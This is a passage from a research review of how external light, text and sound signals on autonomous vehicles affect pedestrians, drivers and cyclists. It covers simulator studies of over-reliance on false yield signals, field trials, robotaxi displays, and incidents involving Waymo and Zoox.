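In *Investigating the Effects of External Communication and Automation Behavior on Manual Drivers*, Colley, Fabian and Rukzio (2022) had 19 people aged 20 to 30 drive using a steering wheel and a headset, and 17 finished. Each drove through the junction from the south eight times. The AV opposite either went first or yielded, and it either signalled this or did not. The car from the east was either another AV or a car with a simulated human driver.

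The signal was a moving arrow on the grille, together with an animation projected on the road. A red arrow that slowed down meant that the AV was stopping, and a green arrow that moved steadily meant that it was driving. These were the averages:

| | No signal | Signal | AV yielded | AV went first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured** | | | | |
| Time in the junction | 10.62 s | 7.93 s | 6.07 s | 12.48 s |
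| Smallest distance to the AV | 2.17 m | 2.45 m | 1.90 m | 2.73 m |
| **Rated** | | | | |
| Mental workload (1 to 20) | 9.46 | 7.71 | 9.49 | 7.68 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 1.06 | 1.55 | 0.90 | 1.71 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. The signal saved 2.7 seconds on average, but the times without a signal had a standard deviation of 18 seconds, far more than their mean, so a few very long waits probably account for much of the difference. A signal that only prevented the longest standstills would still be useful.

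Three drivers crashed, all in the 34 drives where the AV went first without signalling. There were no crashes in the 34 drives where it signalled and went first. If the signal made no difference, all three crashes would still happen in the drives without it about one time in eight, so they are weak evidence that signalling prevents crashes. Colley and colleagues also suspect that people would drive more carefully on a real road.

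When the AV yielded, drivers got through in half the time because they didn't have to wait for it, but they found this more demanding and less safe, and understood the AV less well. This is probably because a driver whom the AV let through still had to worry about the car from the east. Imbsweiler similarly found that drivers in simple deadlocks think it more cooperative when they can go first, but in complex ones prefer the other driver to go first. An AV programmed to yield may therefore make a busy deadlock worse for human drivers.

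The participants' trust in the AV did not change significantly with the signal. They rated the signalling AV as friendlier but less polite.

Some participants couldn't tell whether a red arrow meant that they should stop or that the AV was stopping. Others found it odd that an AV could indicate a left turn and yield at the same time. The confusion about colour is serious because the Ulm team based its arrows on the Munich ones but changed the meaning of green from "the AV is yielding" to "the AV is going". A driver who had learned the Munich version and met the Ulm one could pull out in front of a moving car.

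Drivers also missed the projection on the road in about a quarter of cases. *Passing through the bottleneck* (Rettenmaier, Pietsch and colleagues, 2019) reported an earlier simulator study with 46 drivers. According to the Ulm team, that study found that grille displays were easier to see than projections, especially from a distance.

The same 17 people also drove towards a green traffic light while a fire engine approached from a side street. An AV in the side street either pulled over to let the fire engine pass or drove into the junction to block it, so that nobody would hit the fire engine. Both times, the AV displayed moving arrows and a text about the fire engine. Six people crashed when the AV blocked the junction, and none when it pulled over. The arrows left five participants unsure whether the AV itself would keep driving. Explaining an unfamiliar manoeuvre with a signal evidently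 doesn't make people expect it.

### One light for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

Pedestrians and cyclists would also see a signal meant for drivers. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether one design suits all three groups. Forty people aged 21 to 30 each walked, drove a simulated car and pedalled a stationary bicycle in virtual reality. The signal was a cyan band around all four sides of the AV that pulsed slowly when the AV was yielding.

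The participants crossed a two-lane road as pedestrians and faced the three-car deadlock as drivers. As cyclists, they rode straight on at a junction and had priority over AVs turning right across their path. Each scene had one version with no distraction, one with people standing nearby, and one with somebody crossing the participant's path. Each person completed every version with and without the light, for a total of 18 runs.

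With the light, ratings of perceived safety rose from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to 3, and ratings of trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 on a scale from 1 to 5. Mental demand fell from 10.24 to 7.81 out of 20. The benefit was similar in all three roles, and Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve them all.

The measured times do not show the same pattern:

| Role | Time before entering the road or junction, without the light | With the light | Result |
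|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | No significant difference | No significant difference | Unchanged |
| Driver | 15.05 s | 13.79 s | Faster (p = 0.007) |
| Cyclist | 18.84 s | 20.24 s | Slower (p = 0.032) |

The pedestrians may have had little chance to benefit. The AV that was going to stop for them arrived after 18 seconds, while they entered the road after 13 to 18 seconds on average, depending on the distraction. If both times were measured from the same moment, many had left the kerb before the AV arrived, as pedestrians did at the Marineterrein.

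It is harder to explain why cyclists were slower when the AV had the light. They looked at the AV more in this condition, except in the scene with people standing nearby, and may have waited for the light to pulse before riding on. If so, cyclists with priority in effect lost it. The simulated bicycle braked too slowly both with and without the light, so this can't account for the difference. Total riding time did not differ significantly, so the cyclists may have made up some of the delay.

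The conclusion that one light suits everyone is therefore based on how people felt. In the measurements, the light helped drivers, had no detectable effect on pedestrians and slowed cyclists down.

It is also unclear how well people understand the light strip without an explanation. According to the method section, participants received none, to test whether the strip was intuitive. But the instructions in the appendix told them that it would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. Some participants complained that the signal came late, apparently only once the AV had stopped. Colley and colleagues recommend signalling earlier, three to five seconds before the AV arrives.

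The study's biggest gap is that the AV yielded in every run. The results show how people react to a light that confirms a stop, but not what they do when an AV equipped with the light drives on. This matters most for cyclists, because an AV turning right may cut in front of them, as the Oslo shuttles often did. In those encounters the band would have stayed dark, and a cyclist would have had to notice that it was off. The AVs without a light also stopped in the experiment, so participants had no reason to learn that a dark AV might not stop.

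### Why a standstill may suit a signal best

When an AV is moving, other drivers can judge its intent from its motion as well as from a light. At narrow passages, a one-metre sideways shift worked nearly as well as a display. In a deadlock the AV is stationary, so drivers cannot tell from its motion whether it is waiting for them or about to set off.

Human drivers often try to break these deadlocks by creeping forward, but a car that pulls away at 1 m/s² moves only half a metre in the first second. The other driver has to decide whether that movement means the car is going, and may be creeping forward too. When both notice, both stop and the deadlock resumes. An external light on an AV can signal that it is about to go before it moves, and can partly replace the wave that a human driver could use.

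The signal has to show what the AV will do, and in a three-car deadlock it should probably show that the AV is going. A marker lamp would leave everybody waiting. A yield light is little better, because the drivers from the south and east can both see it, take it as their turn, and drive into each other's path.

The Ulm experiments could not test this, because the simulation controlled the car from the east and the participant was the only person at the junction. A fairer test would put two people in linked simulators and let both see the light.

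A signal is useful in a deadlock because the vehicles are standing still, but that also makes the signal hard to check. A driver approaching a narrow passage can compare the AV's arrow with its speed and position, and hesitate if they disagree. A driver facing a stationary AV has only the light to go on. If the light wrongly shows that the AV is yielding, the driver may not find out until the AV starts to move, and may already be in its path by then.

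## When the signal is wrong: experiments on over-reliance

Over-reliance means acting on a signal without checking whether the vehicle's movement agrees with it. Except in the Munich simulator studies, the signals in the experiments described so far were nearly always right, so people who looked less at a signalling AV, as in the Delft experiment by Feng and colleagues, came to no harm. Researchers have to make the signal wrong to see over-reliance clearly.

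### A light on a car that kept going

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) tested over-reliance in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, with 60 people aged 18 to 35 at the University of Leeds. Participants stood in a room-sized simulator that projected a virtual street around them, and they could walk across the street's single 4.2-metre lane. In each of 50 trials, an AV came round a blind corner at 48 km/h and either stopped 3 metres short of them or drove past. In most of the trials where the car was going to stop, a thick white band of light around it pulsed. The researchers had told participants that the light meant the car was yielding, and that a car without the light might or might not yield.

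In the first 36 trials, the light came on 18 times, and the car stopped each time. In the 37th trial, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at full speed. At 48 km/h, it covers that distance in 2.8 seconds. Someone who took 0.8 seconds to react and then walked at 1.2 metres per second would be 2.4 metres into the road by then, in the car's path.

Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 (36 per cent) were on the road when the car passed. Kaleefathullah and colleagues don't count the collisions, but they report that the car hit some people who had walked more than a metre onto the road. Others noticed in time and stepped back.

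The same car had also driven past each person 12 times without the light. In those 636 encounters, somebody was on the road only four times, so the light made a very large difference. The team had excluded seven people who kept walking in front of cars that weren't stopping, which makes the contrast look clearer, but they report that their statistical tests gave much the same results with everyone included.

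Every group received a false signal. The experiment compared people used to an early light, which came on one second before the car began to brake, with people used to a late one, which came on one second after. The team expected the early light to make people more careless. After 12 more trials with a correct signal, they gave everyone a second false signal.

| On the road when the car passed | Used to the early light (28 people) | Used to the late light (25 people) |
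|---|---|---|
| First false signal | 10 (36%) | 9 (36%) |
| Second false signal | 0 | 5 (20%) |

The first time the light was wrong, the people used to the late light had a good chance to notice. Until then, the car had always been braking for a second and had slowed by 8 to 11 km/h when the light came on. This time it had not slowed at all, yet they stepped out just as often as the others. It seems many of them weren't comparing the light with the car's speed.

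Trust fell to averages between 1.6 and 2.4 out of 10 during the false signals and recovered almost at once when the light was right again. Caution lasted longer, with both groups entering the road later in the 12 trials after the first false signal than in the 12 before it. The group used to the early light also trusted the car somewhat less in those later trials. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suspect that this group had learned to wait and check the car's movement, because an early light leaves time for that. The difference between the groups at the second false signal is statistically significant (p = 0.019), but it went against the team's prediction, so it needs to be replicated.

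### Nine people who all waited

An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) had 18 people walk up to a virtual road 12 times while an AV approached at 30 km/h. A display on its grille showed a green person if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it wasn't. For nine of the participants, the display was wrong in the ninth trial. Some of them saw a green person on a car that drove on, and the others saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped.

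All nine waited, and nobody was hit. This doesn't contradict the Leeds result, because only four or five of them saw the dangerous version. If 36 per cent of people step out in that situation, the chance that nobody in a group that small would do so is between one in nine and one in six. The participants also took 13 seconds on average to step onto the road, although the car would have driven past within about 5 seconds of appearing. Most of them probably waited until it had stopped, and a false green person can't endanger someone who does that.

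The people who saw a yellow hand on a stopped car also relied on the display. They stood in front of the car and told the experimenter they were waiting because of the hand. A false "don't go" is unlikely to injure anyone, but it can cause a deadlock.

Holländer and colleagues conclude that a single fault strongly reduces people's sense of safety and their confidence in the vehicle. Their averages by trial show a sharp dip at the ninth trial and a recovery at the tenth. But the test they cite compares the groups over all 12 trials, and there the group that saw the fault gave higher ratings, for example 4.31 against 3.88 out of 5 for safety. The dip therefore supports their conclusion, but the test does not. Seven of the nine people who had seen the fault later said that the vehicle had behaved as expected.

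### Older pedestrians

Older people are more likely to be badly hurt if they trust a false signal. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* (Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 people aged 23 to 38 with 17 aged 65 to 77. Participants watched videos of a car approaching at 15 km/h through a university car park, which the researchers treated as a shared space, and imagined walking across an empty parking bay. A steady light in the windscreen meant the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant it would let them cross.

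Average trust was 5.32 out of 7 after 18 videos in which the light was right. It was 4.04 after another 18, six with a wrong light. The older group trusted the light more overall, 5.17 compared with 4.29, and felt safer. Their ratings of the light's usefulness also fell less after the faults, but their trust did not clearly fall less. The study therefore suggests that older people start with more trust rather than ignore faults.

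These are opinions about videos. Hensch and colleagues had participants press a key when they would no longer cross, but they report only the questionnaire answers. The faults were also milder than the one in Leeds. When the sweeping light was wrong, the car drove past the bay. In the dangerous videos, the car turned into the bay with only the steady light on, so the problem was a missing signal. It is still unknown whether older people step out in front of a car that falsely shows it will yield.

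### Three routes to a false signal

A fault in the lamp or its software can turn the light on when the vehicle has no plan to stop. All three experiments above simulated this fault. It is the easiest to deal with, because the vehicle can compare the lamp with its own plan and switch the lamp off when they disagree.

The vehicle can also change its plan after signaling. If the software loses track of a pedestrian or predicts that the person won't cross, a signal that was true when it came on becomes false, even though the lamp is working correctly. About half the drivers in the Munich simulator crashed after the arrow switched from green to orange, so correcting the signal promptly may not be enough. A developer could require the vehicle to keep yielding once it has signaled that it will, for as long as anyone is near its path, but this would delay the vehicle whenever the person didn't want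 to cross.

Finally, a pedestrian can act on a correct signal meant for someone else. Kaleefathullah and colleagues also considered this case, in which an AV signals to someone farther down the road and drives past anyone standing nearer. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*. Thirty people in virtual reality stood at a road with a red traffic light and a short queue of cars 34 metres to their left. Two cars came from the right at 48 km/h, and participants could cross between them. The second car began to brake when it was 40 metres away. In 24 of every 30 trials it stopped for the pedestrian, and in the other six it was braking for the traffic light and drove past the pedestrian.

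The two kinds of braking are hard to tell apart because, going by the published figures, the speeds differ by only about 3 km/h after one second. The car that is stopping for the traffic light passes the pedestrian after about 3.8 seconds, still travelling at 27 km/h.

The second car signalled as soon as it began to brake, whatever it was braking for. In one block of trials it flashed its headlights three times, in another a cyan light band pulsed slowly, and in a third it had no signal. Nobody explained what the signals meant. Lee and colleagues counted 14 collisions, all when the car was braking for the traffic light, after leaving out one person whom the car had hit in nearly every such trial. Eleven happened in 174 trials with the flashing headlights, and three in 348 trials across the other two conditions.

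British drivers commonly flash their headlights to let someone go first, although the Highway Code doesn't allow that use, so the participants believed they knew what the flash meant. The unfamiliar light band hardly changed when people crossed, whether or not the car was yielding. A signal that nobody understands is fairly safe but doesn't help pedestrians.

Only five people were involved in the 14 collisions, so some pedestrians are much easier to mislead than others. Most collisions happened early in the experiment, and people grew more careful with practice. With the headlights, they also took longer to start crossing in front of cars that really were yielding, so the misaddressed signals cancelled out some of the time a good signal would have saved.

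### "Walk", with another car in the next lane

An AV's WALK signal can be correct for that AV and still be dangerous when a human-driven car is coming in the next lane, as in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. The stopped AV may also hide the pedestrian from that car's driver.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, measured how much the wording of a car's display matters. Forty-five people aged 20 to 28 crossed two lanes of virtual traffic moving at 14.4 km/h. In the relevant trials, the cars in one lane yielded and those in the other did not. A car could display an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"), a description of its own behaviour ("Braking" or "Driving"), or nothing. The researchers counted people as misled if the time they spent looking at the non-yielding cars and the time they spent waiting for them were both below a threshold taken from trials in which the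 yielding cars had no display.

| The yielding car displayed | The other lane displayed nothing | The other lane displayed "Driving" | The other lane displayed "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Near lane yielded, far lane did not** | | | |
| "Walk" | 42.2% misled | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| "Braking" | 15.6% | 28.9% | 31.1% |
| **Far lane yielded, near lane did not** | | | |
| "Walk" | 53.3% | 8.9% | 46.7% |
| "Braking" | 11.1% | 6.7% | 11.1% |

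The column in which the other lane displayed nothing is closest to mixed traffic, since human-driven cars have no display. In that column, "Walk" misled roughly three to five times as many people as "Braking". When both lanes had displays, the order reversed in the upper half of the table. The far-lane results are also odd, because "Stop" on the nearest car did little to cancel "Walk" on the car behind it. Each cell has only 45 people and the reasons for these patterns are unclear, but a design that is safer on a street with few AVs may not be safer once most vehicles signal.

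"Misled" here means inattentive and hasty, not hit. In the far lane, the odds of a serious conflict, which Ye and colleagues define as a post-encroachment time below 1.5 seconds, were about 2.4 times as high for people who were misled there as for those who weren't. In the near lane, they were about 5.3 times as high. All the cars in the simulation drove themselves, and those that weren't yielding never reacted, whereas a human driver might brake for someone who steps out.

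Participants nevertheless rated "Walk" and "Stop" as more useful and more satisfying than "Braking" and "Driving". A company that chose its display based on pedestrians' ratings would therefore choose "Walk" and "Stop", which misled more of them next to a car without a display.

### How often it would happen

As an illustration, not an estimate, a city might have 3,000 AVs that each signal 50 times a day. If one signal in 10,000 were false, 15 of the 150,000 daily signals would be false. If one person saw each false signal and a third of those people stepped out, as in Leeds, five people a day would step in front of a vehicle that had not planned to stop.

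Most of the five would probably be safe, because a working AV brakes for somebody in the road. In the Leeds scenario, a pedestrian who reacted to the light in 0.8 seconds would step out with the car still 27 metres away. With hard braking on dry asphalt and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car could stop in about 16 metres. The main danger is a single fault that causes both a false signal and a failure to brake, as may happen when the software has lost track of a pedestrian.

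Rare false signals also have a drawback, because the added caution after one might well fade before the next. Someone who acted on five signals a day would encounter a false one about every five and a half years. The Leeds team measured the caution only in the 13 trials that followed the first false signal.

Signals that people wrongly take as meant for them could be far more common than faulty signals. If one correct signal in a hundred also reached someone who made this mistake, the same fleet would produce 1,500 such cases a day, and the vehicles' fault checks would not detect them.

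### Remedies and their tests

Designers could have vehicles show what they intend to do instead of telling pedestrians what to do. Ye and colleagues tested this, and "Braking" did much better than "Walk" next to a lane without displays. But the Leeds light band also signaled intent, and more than a third of people followed it into the road.

Another proposal is to switch the light on only once the vehicle is braking. In the Leeds experiment, people used to the late light stepped out as often as the others, but this tested only the habits that a late light creates. A lamp wired so that it cannot come on without braking would have prevented the Leeds failure. However, the signals tested by Lee and colleagues came on only when the car braked, and people still walked into cars with flashing headlights because those cars were braking for a traffic light. Waiting until the car brakes also reduces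 the light's benefit. People in Leeds crossed earlier with the late light than with none, but not as early as with the light that came on before braking.

Kaleefathullah et al. and Holländer et al. both recommend teaching people that signals can be wrong or meant for others, and that they should check the vehicle's movement. Neither team tested such a lesson. Both explained beforehand what a correct signal meant but did not mention faults. The contrast with the unexplained light band suggests that explaining a signal makes it both more useful and easier to over-rely on.

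Experiencing a false signal does reduce over-reliance, at least briefly. Among the people used to the early light, the number on the road fell from ten to none after a single false signal. A demonstration in a simulator might have the same effect without putting anyone at risk, but it would reach few of the people who walk past AVs. Learning to check the car's movement also does not help people who cannot see it.

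## Signals on vehicles in real traffic, from test fleets to robotaxis

Researchers can safely test incorrect signals in simulators, but simulators can't show whether people on a busy street would notice a signal at all. Companies were thinking about such signals before most of the experiments began. Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), the earliest known patent on the subject, has a priority date of 27 September 2012. It now belongs to Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project.

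In the patented method, the car's sensors detect a pedestrian who is about to cross, its computer decides whether to stop, slow down or drive on, and a sign, light or loudspeaker then announces the decision. Because the announcement conveys a decision the car has already made, it is in principle an intent signal. But the patent's examples also include a flashing stop sign on the car's door, which is an instruction to the pedestrian.

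In *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) found six later patents from other companies. Uber and Lyft proposed displays that change with the viewer's position, which might prevent some of the collisions that headlight signals meant for someone else caused in the Leeds simulator. General Motors patented a response to people who deliberately obstruct an AV, starting with lights and sounds and ending with a new route or a call to the authorities.

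### Ford's van in Arlington

Ford and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute took a signal onto public roads in August 2017. They drove a Transit Connect van around Arlington, Virginia, with the driver hidden in a seat costume. Ford (2017) explains that the team rejected text because not everyone reads the same language, and symbols because people often fail to recognise them. It settled on a light bar on the windscreen with three white signals:

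- Two lights moving from side to side meant that the van was yielding.
- A steady light meant that it was driving itself.
- A rapidly blinking light meant that it was setting off from a stop.

The team collected more than 150 hours of data over about 1,800 miles, at an average speed of about 12 mph. They turned on the signals more than 1,650 times, or about 11 times an hour, at junctions, in car parks and garages, and on airport roads.

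Shutko and colleagues reported the results in 2018. Their main finding was that pedestrians did not glance at the van more often when it had the signal than when it didn't, according to *External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022), a review of the arguments for and against such signals. Some people also mistook the lights for sensors.

The glance count is hard to interpret. Pedestrians may not have noticed the lights, or they may have noticed them in the one glance they would have given any van. A signal that worked well might even reduce glances, as the signals in the virtual Marineterrein reduced looking time. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to know whether people set off sooner or hesitated less.

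Ford also said that the signals "did not encourage any unsafe behavior by other road users", according to Smart Cities Dive. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but the trial was too small to rule out rare problems. Even if a pedestrian had been present at all 1,650 activations and none had reacted unsafely, the true rate of unsafe reactions could still be as high as about 1 in 550. A human was driving the van, and Ford describes no tests with false signals, so the trial doesn't show whether people would rely too much on the signals.

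### A signal that people liked and did not see

In a busy urban area, Cefkin, Zhang and colleagues tested a light strip that showed what the car intended to do (*Multi-methods Research to Examine External HMI for Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2019). De Winter and Dodou report that pedestrians often did not notice the strip. In interviews afterwards, most people still liked the idea of such a signal and said they would pay more attention to it once they were used to it.

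People can like a signal that had no effect on them, so asking them only whether they want one will overstate its value. They may still be right that they would get used to it. A pedestrian in Arlington in 2017 had no reason to look for a light bar on a van, but a resident of a city with robotaxis may pass several of them every day.

The hidden-driver trial in Nottingham by Large and colleagues gives more detail on when people notice a signal. The car, a Nissan Leaf, drove around the university campus past three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing place, and gave way to everybody. A researcher in the back seat, posing as a passenger, changed the signals by hand as the car began to brake. In one version, an LED panel on the bonnet showed a face that smiled, with a speech bubble saying it was giving way. The second version showed a picture of a car with the words "giving way", and the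 third had only a light moving along a strip above the windscreen.

Of the 64 people who answered the survey, 43 had been waiting to cross. Twenty-five of them said they had not noticed a display before deciding to cross, and only ten said it had influenced their decision. The car braked gently and always stopped, mostly at crossings where pedestrians had priority anyway, so they could learn little more from the display.

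People's answers about what they use and what they want also differ. When asked what had mattered most when they crossed, people named the car's speed, distance or position in 50 of 62 answers and the display in ten. When asked what a future AV should communicate, they named a gesture, a light, a sound, eye contact or text in 25 of 35 answers.

The video shows what the displays did to people who were already on the road:

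| | Face | Picture of a car | Moving light | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians filmed | 276 | 71 | 74 | 99 |
| Average time looking at the car | 2.9 s | 2.3 s | 1.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Gestures per 100 pedestrians | 9 | 18 | 22 | 9 |

People took 8.5 seconds on average to cross in front of the face and 7.6 seconds when there was no signal. Some stopped to take a photograph. The most likely explanation for the slower crossings is curiosity, which would wear off. Crowding may also explain them, because people in a crowd walk more slowly. The researchers filmed each version for the same length of time, and nearly three times as many people walked past the face as past the car without a signal. The face may have been on display when lectures ended.

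Most of the gestures were thanks, even though the driver's seat looked empty. Over 80 per cent of pedestrians kept their walking speed in every version, and only four of the 520 went behind the car. On this evidence, the displays changed what people looked at but had little effect on whether they crossed.

Signals may be harder to follow when there are several of them. In the Virginia Tech study *Impact of Highly Automated Vehicle (HAV) External Communication on Vulnerable Road User* (Rossi-Alvarez, Klauer and colleagues, 2022), participants struggled to watch the light patterns on two vehicles at once. They concentrated on the vehicle that seemed more dangerous and, while turning their heads back and forth, missed a short change of pattern called "Ready". A light that lasts a second or two in a test with one car therefore needs to stay on longer at a junction.

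### Real vehicles and better results

Other trials with real vehicles have had more favourable results, though mostly in what people said. In *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018) put lights at the top of a car's windscreen to show that it was in automated mode and what it was about to do. They tested the lights with nine pedestrians at a zebra crossing, then with 24 in a car park, where priority is usually negotiable. A hidden arrangement again made the car seem to drive itself.

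In the car park, people felt significantly less safe with the apparently driverless car than with an ordinary one, but not when its signal lights were on. Unlike the pedestrians in Arlington, the participants had taken a short training course that explained the signals, and they had a reason to look for them because they knew they were in an experiment. The result therefore shows how people may feel about a signal they have learned to read, but not whether they would learn it on their own.

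In a 2021 study described by de Winter and Dodou, Monzel and colleagues fitted front brake lights to 102 vehicles at an airport for three and a half months. Afterwards, 197 staff members rated how often they had had good and bad experiences with the lights, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). The averages were 3.35 for good experiences and 1.99 for bad ones. These moderately positive ratings come from people who had time to get past the novelty, but airport staff are a trained group in a closed area, unlike the public in a town square.

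Forke and colleagues interviewed 30 pedestrians who had met an automated shuttle in mixed traffic. The shuttle showed its intention and its awareness of other road users. Seventeen people called this communication necessary and eight called it helpful, but only 16 said it had made the shuttle easier to understand or predict. The other 14 had noticed no difference, including at least nine of those who had called the communication necessary or helpful.

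Tests with real vehicles at controlled crossings fall between these trials and virtual reality. *Go Ahead, Please!*, a 2022 study from the Technical University of Munich, compared pedestrians' reactions to several signals at such a crossing. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2024) used an AV with displays inside and outside at a crosswalk. Researchers can measure behaviour more precisely in these tests than on a street, but participants know that someone is looking after their safety.

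Few tests with real vehicles include a car that doesn't stop, but *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) does. The team rented an AV, limited it to 20 km/h and cordoned off an open area. Twenty people encountered the vehicle, which displayed a red or green light strip, animated eyes that looked towards or away from them, or no signal. It either stopped about 3 metres short of the pedestrian or drove past.

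The team also had an AI model watch videos of the same encounters while playing the part of each participant. The simulated pedestrians took 5.07 seconds to cross on average, compared with 5.25 for the real ones, but they varied much less. This seriously limits the use of such simulations in research on over-reliance. All the collisions in the experiment by Lee, Sidorov and colleagues involved a handful of people, and a simulation that reproduces the average pedestrian will leave out people like them.

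### What robotaxis show and sound

Robotaxi companies have adopted only a small part of what researchers and carmakers have proposed. Tran and colleagues counted 29 concepts for passenger cars, with projected crossings, smiles and artificial eyes among them, but only ten signals in use on passenger vehicles. They describe the following signals:

| Operator | Signals outside the vehicle |
|---|---|
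| Waymo | A display in a dome on the roof, with rider identification, icons and messages, plus several sounds |
| Zoox | Coloured lights and ordinary turn indicators |
| Baidu Apollo, Pony.ai | No widely used dedicated signal on record, so people rely on motion cues |
| WeRide | An ordinary horn, used in line with local traffic culture |
| Navya, Drive.ai | Text, symbols and emoji, sometimes with sound |

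Most of the documented fleets in China, where Baidu Apollo, Pony.ai and WeRide are based, appear to run without dedicated signals. They could help show whether AVs can manage without such signals. Comparing these fleets with Waymo's would prove little, however, because the cities, driving software and pedestrian habits also differ.

In 2020 Waymo put LED domes on the roofs of its cars that showed an identifier to help waiting riders find their taxi. By 2023 it had added yellow and green icons that warn of people crossing or getting in and out, a message telling cyclists that a door is about to open, and sound alerts for communicating with emergency services. In 2025 it added legally required reversing beeps.

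The pedestrian icon comes closest to settling who goes first. It is most useful to the driver behind, who may not know why the car has stopped, as with the Rochester shuttles. According to de Winter and Dodou, the international standards organisation ISO gives this use as an example in its guidance on external signals.

For the pedestrian in front, the icon's benefit is smaller and its risks are those of any yield light.

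Sounds divide in a similar way. Waymo has a melody that helps riders with low vision find their car, but a blind pedestrian can't learn from it whether the car will stop. A horn such as WeRide's has the same drawback as a shuttle's warning bell when pedestrians believe they have priority. Drive.ai worked on horn sounds better suited to the social situation.

Operators could find out fairly quickly whether these signals work. Suppose a company wants to test whether an icon makes pedestrians set off 0.2 seconds sooner, and pedestrians' starting times have a standard deviation of 2 seconds. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the company would need about 1,570 encounters with the icon on and as many with it off. The hypothetical fleet of 3,000 vehicles from the over-reliance example, each yielding 50 times a day, would collect that many in half an hour. Encounters on the same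 street are not independent, so the company might realistically need ten times as many, which would still take only five hours.

Tran and colleagues describe the deployed signals in detail but cite no operator's measurements of how people respond to them. Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers, but these don't isolate the effect of a display, since good driving would produce low crash rates with or without one. Ford's remark about unsafe behaviour does concern people's responses, but it is based on a single van.

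### Is it waiting for me?

Robotaxis often stop for no apparent reason. Hively (September 2026) reported in *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* that some riders had experienced sudden stops as Waymo, Zoox and Tesla expanded their services. To people outside the car, such a stop can look like an offer to go first.

Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) used videos posted on social media to study these stops, a pattern they called "the halting problem". *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026), a study of cleaning robots at an airport, summarises that work. A self-driving car stops, and other drivers can't tell whether it is yielding to them. Sometimes it seems to be waiting for another car but starts to move just as that car does. Both then stop again, and it is unclear who should go.

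People are more likely to post a video of a car that gets stuck than of one that drives off normally, so these recordings can't show how often cars get stuck. They are good evidence of how it happens, which a count of near misses would not show.

The standoff can repeat when both vehicles wait equally long. In a simplified example, a human driver and an AV have both stopped, and each will set off once the other has stood still for two seconds. They start at the same moment, see each other move, brake, and begin counting again. If the AV waited four seconds, the human would go first and the standoff would end. If it waited one second, the AV would go first. The difference between the two waits matters more than their length, and the AV's developers can choose how long it waits.

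A light can also resolve a standoff if it comes on early enough. If the human needs one second to react and would otherwise set off after two, the AV has to signal its start within the first second. A light that comes on with the first movement adds little. Ford described its blinking light both as a sign that the van was about to accelerate and as a sign that it was beginning to accelerate. In a standoff, the light would help only if it came on before the van moved. It would also have to last long enough for someone watching two vehicles to notice it, since people at Virginia Tech missed the "Ready" pattern while watching two vehicles.

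The airport study found a similar chain reaction among people on foot. When a robot halted suddenly, passers-by halted too, and some then didn't know whether to go or to wait for it. Brown and colleagues argue that robots can be good enough to avoid collisions but not good enough to fit smoothly into a public space. On the road, avoiding collisions keeps a company's crash figures low, but vehicles that don't fit smoothly into traffic delay other people.

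### Three incidents

Official reports and company statements from 2024 and 2025 describe several encounters in which an AV or a person misjudged who would go. They suggest that an external signal would have helped in fewer of these cases than one might expect.

On 6 February 2024, a Waymo car hit a cyclist at a four-way stop in San Francisco. By the company's account, the car had stopped, let an oncoming truck go, and then entered the intersection when its turn came. The cyclist, hidden behind the truck, crossed the car's path. The car braked hard, and the cyclist had only scratches.

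At a four-way stop, vehicles take turns, and a cyclist close behind a truck may treat the truck's turn as their own. Waymo's fleet already had the roof display. An early signal that the car was about to move might have warned a cyclist who could see it, but the truck hid the cyclist from the car and probably hid much of the car from the cyclist. It would have been more dependable for the car to wait until it could see the space behind the truck.

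The second case also took place in San Francisco, on 8 May 2025. An empty Zoox robotaxi was turning at low speed and braked to yield to an electric scooter rider, who ran into it. The rider fell beside the vehicle, which then moved again and finished its turn before stopping, without touching the rider a second time. Zoox issued a software recall later that month.

Zoox's coloured lights and indicators, as Tran and colleagues describe them, do not amount to a clear yield signal. A clear signal might have helped here if the rider was looking and if it had come on before the braking. More alarmingly, the robotaxi then set off with a person lying next to it. A light can't prevent that, and one that still showed "yielding" would have made it worse. The recall dealt with how the vehicle moves after a collision.

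In the third case, a Waymo car broke a clear rule. US law requires drivers to wait when a school bus has stopped to let children off. In Atlanta in September 2025, a Waymo car first stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it. Waymo said the bus's flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation in October, the school district in Austin reported similar cases, and Waymo issued a recall in December.

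The Atlanta car carried a fleet display too, but children getting off a bus had no reason to look closely at it, because they already expected traffic to wait for the bus's sign. If the car had shown a yield light while stopped, the light would have become false as soon as the car's plan changed. The useful fix was to make the software recognise the bus and keep waiting.

In all three cases, changing the vehicle's behaviour was a better remedy than adding a signal. Three cases can't show what is typical, and incidents that lead to recalls are bound to be ones where the software was at fault. A list of such incidents also leaves out any collision that a signal prevented.

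### What crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. A report gives the place, the speeds, each party's movement before the crash and a short narrative. It has no separate entry for who believed they had priority or for what the vehicle's display showed. Crashes involving unclear priority therefore tend to be recorded under other categories.

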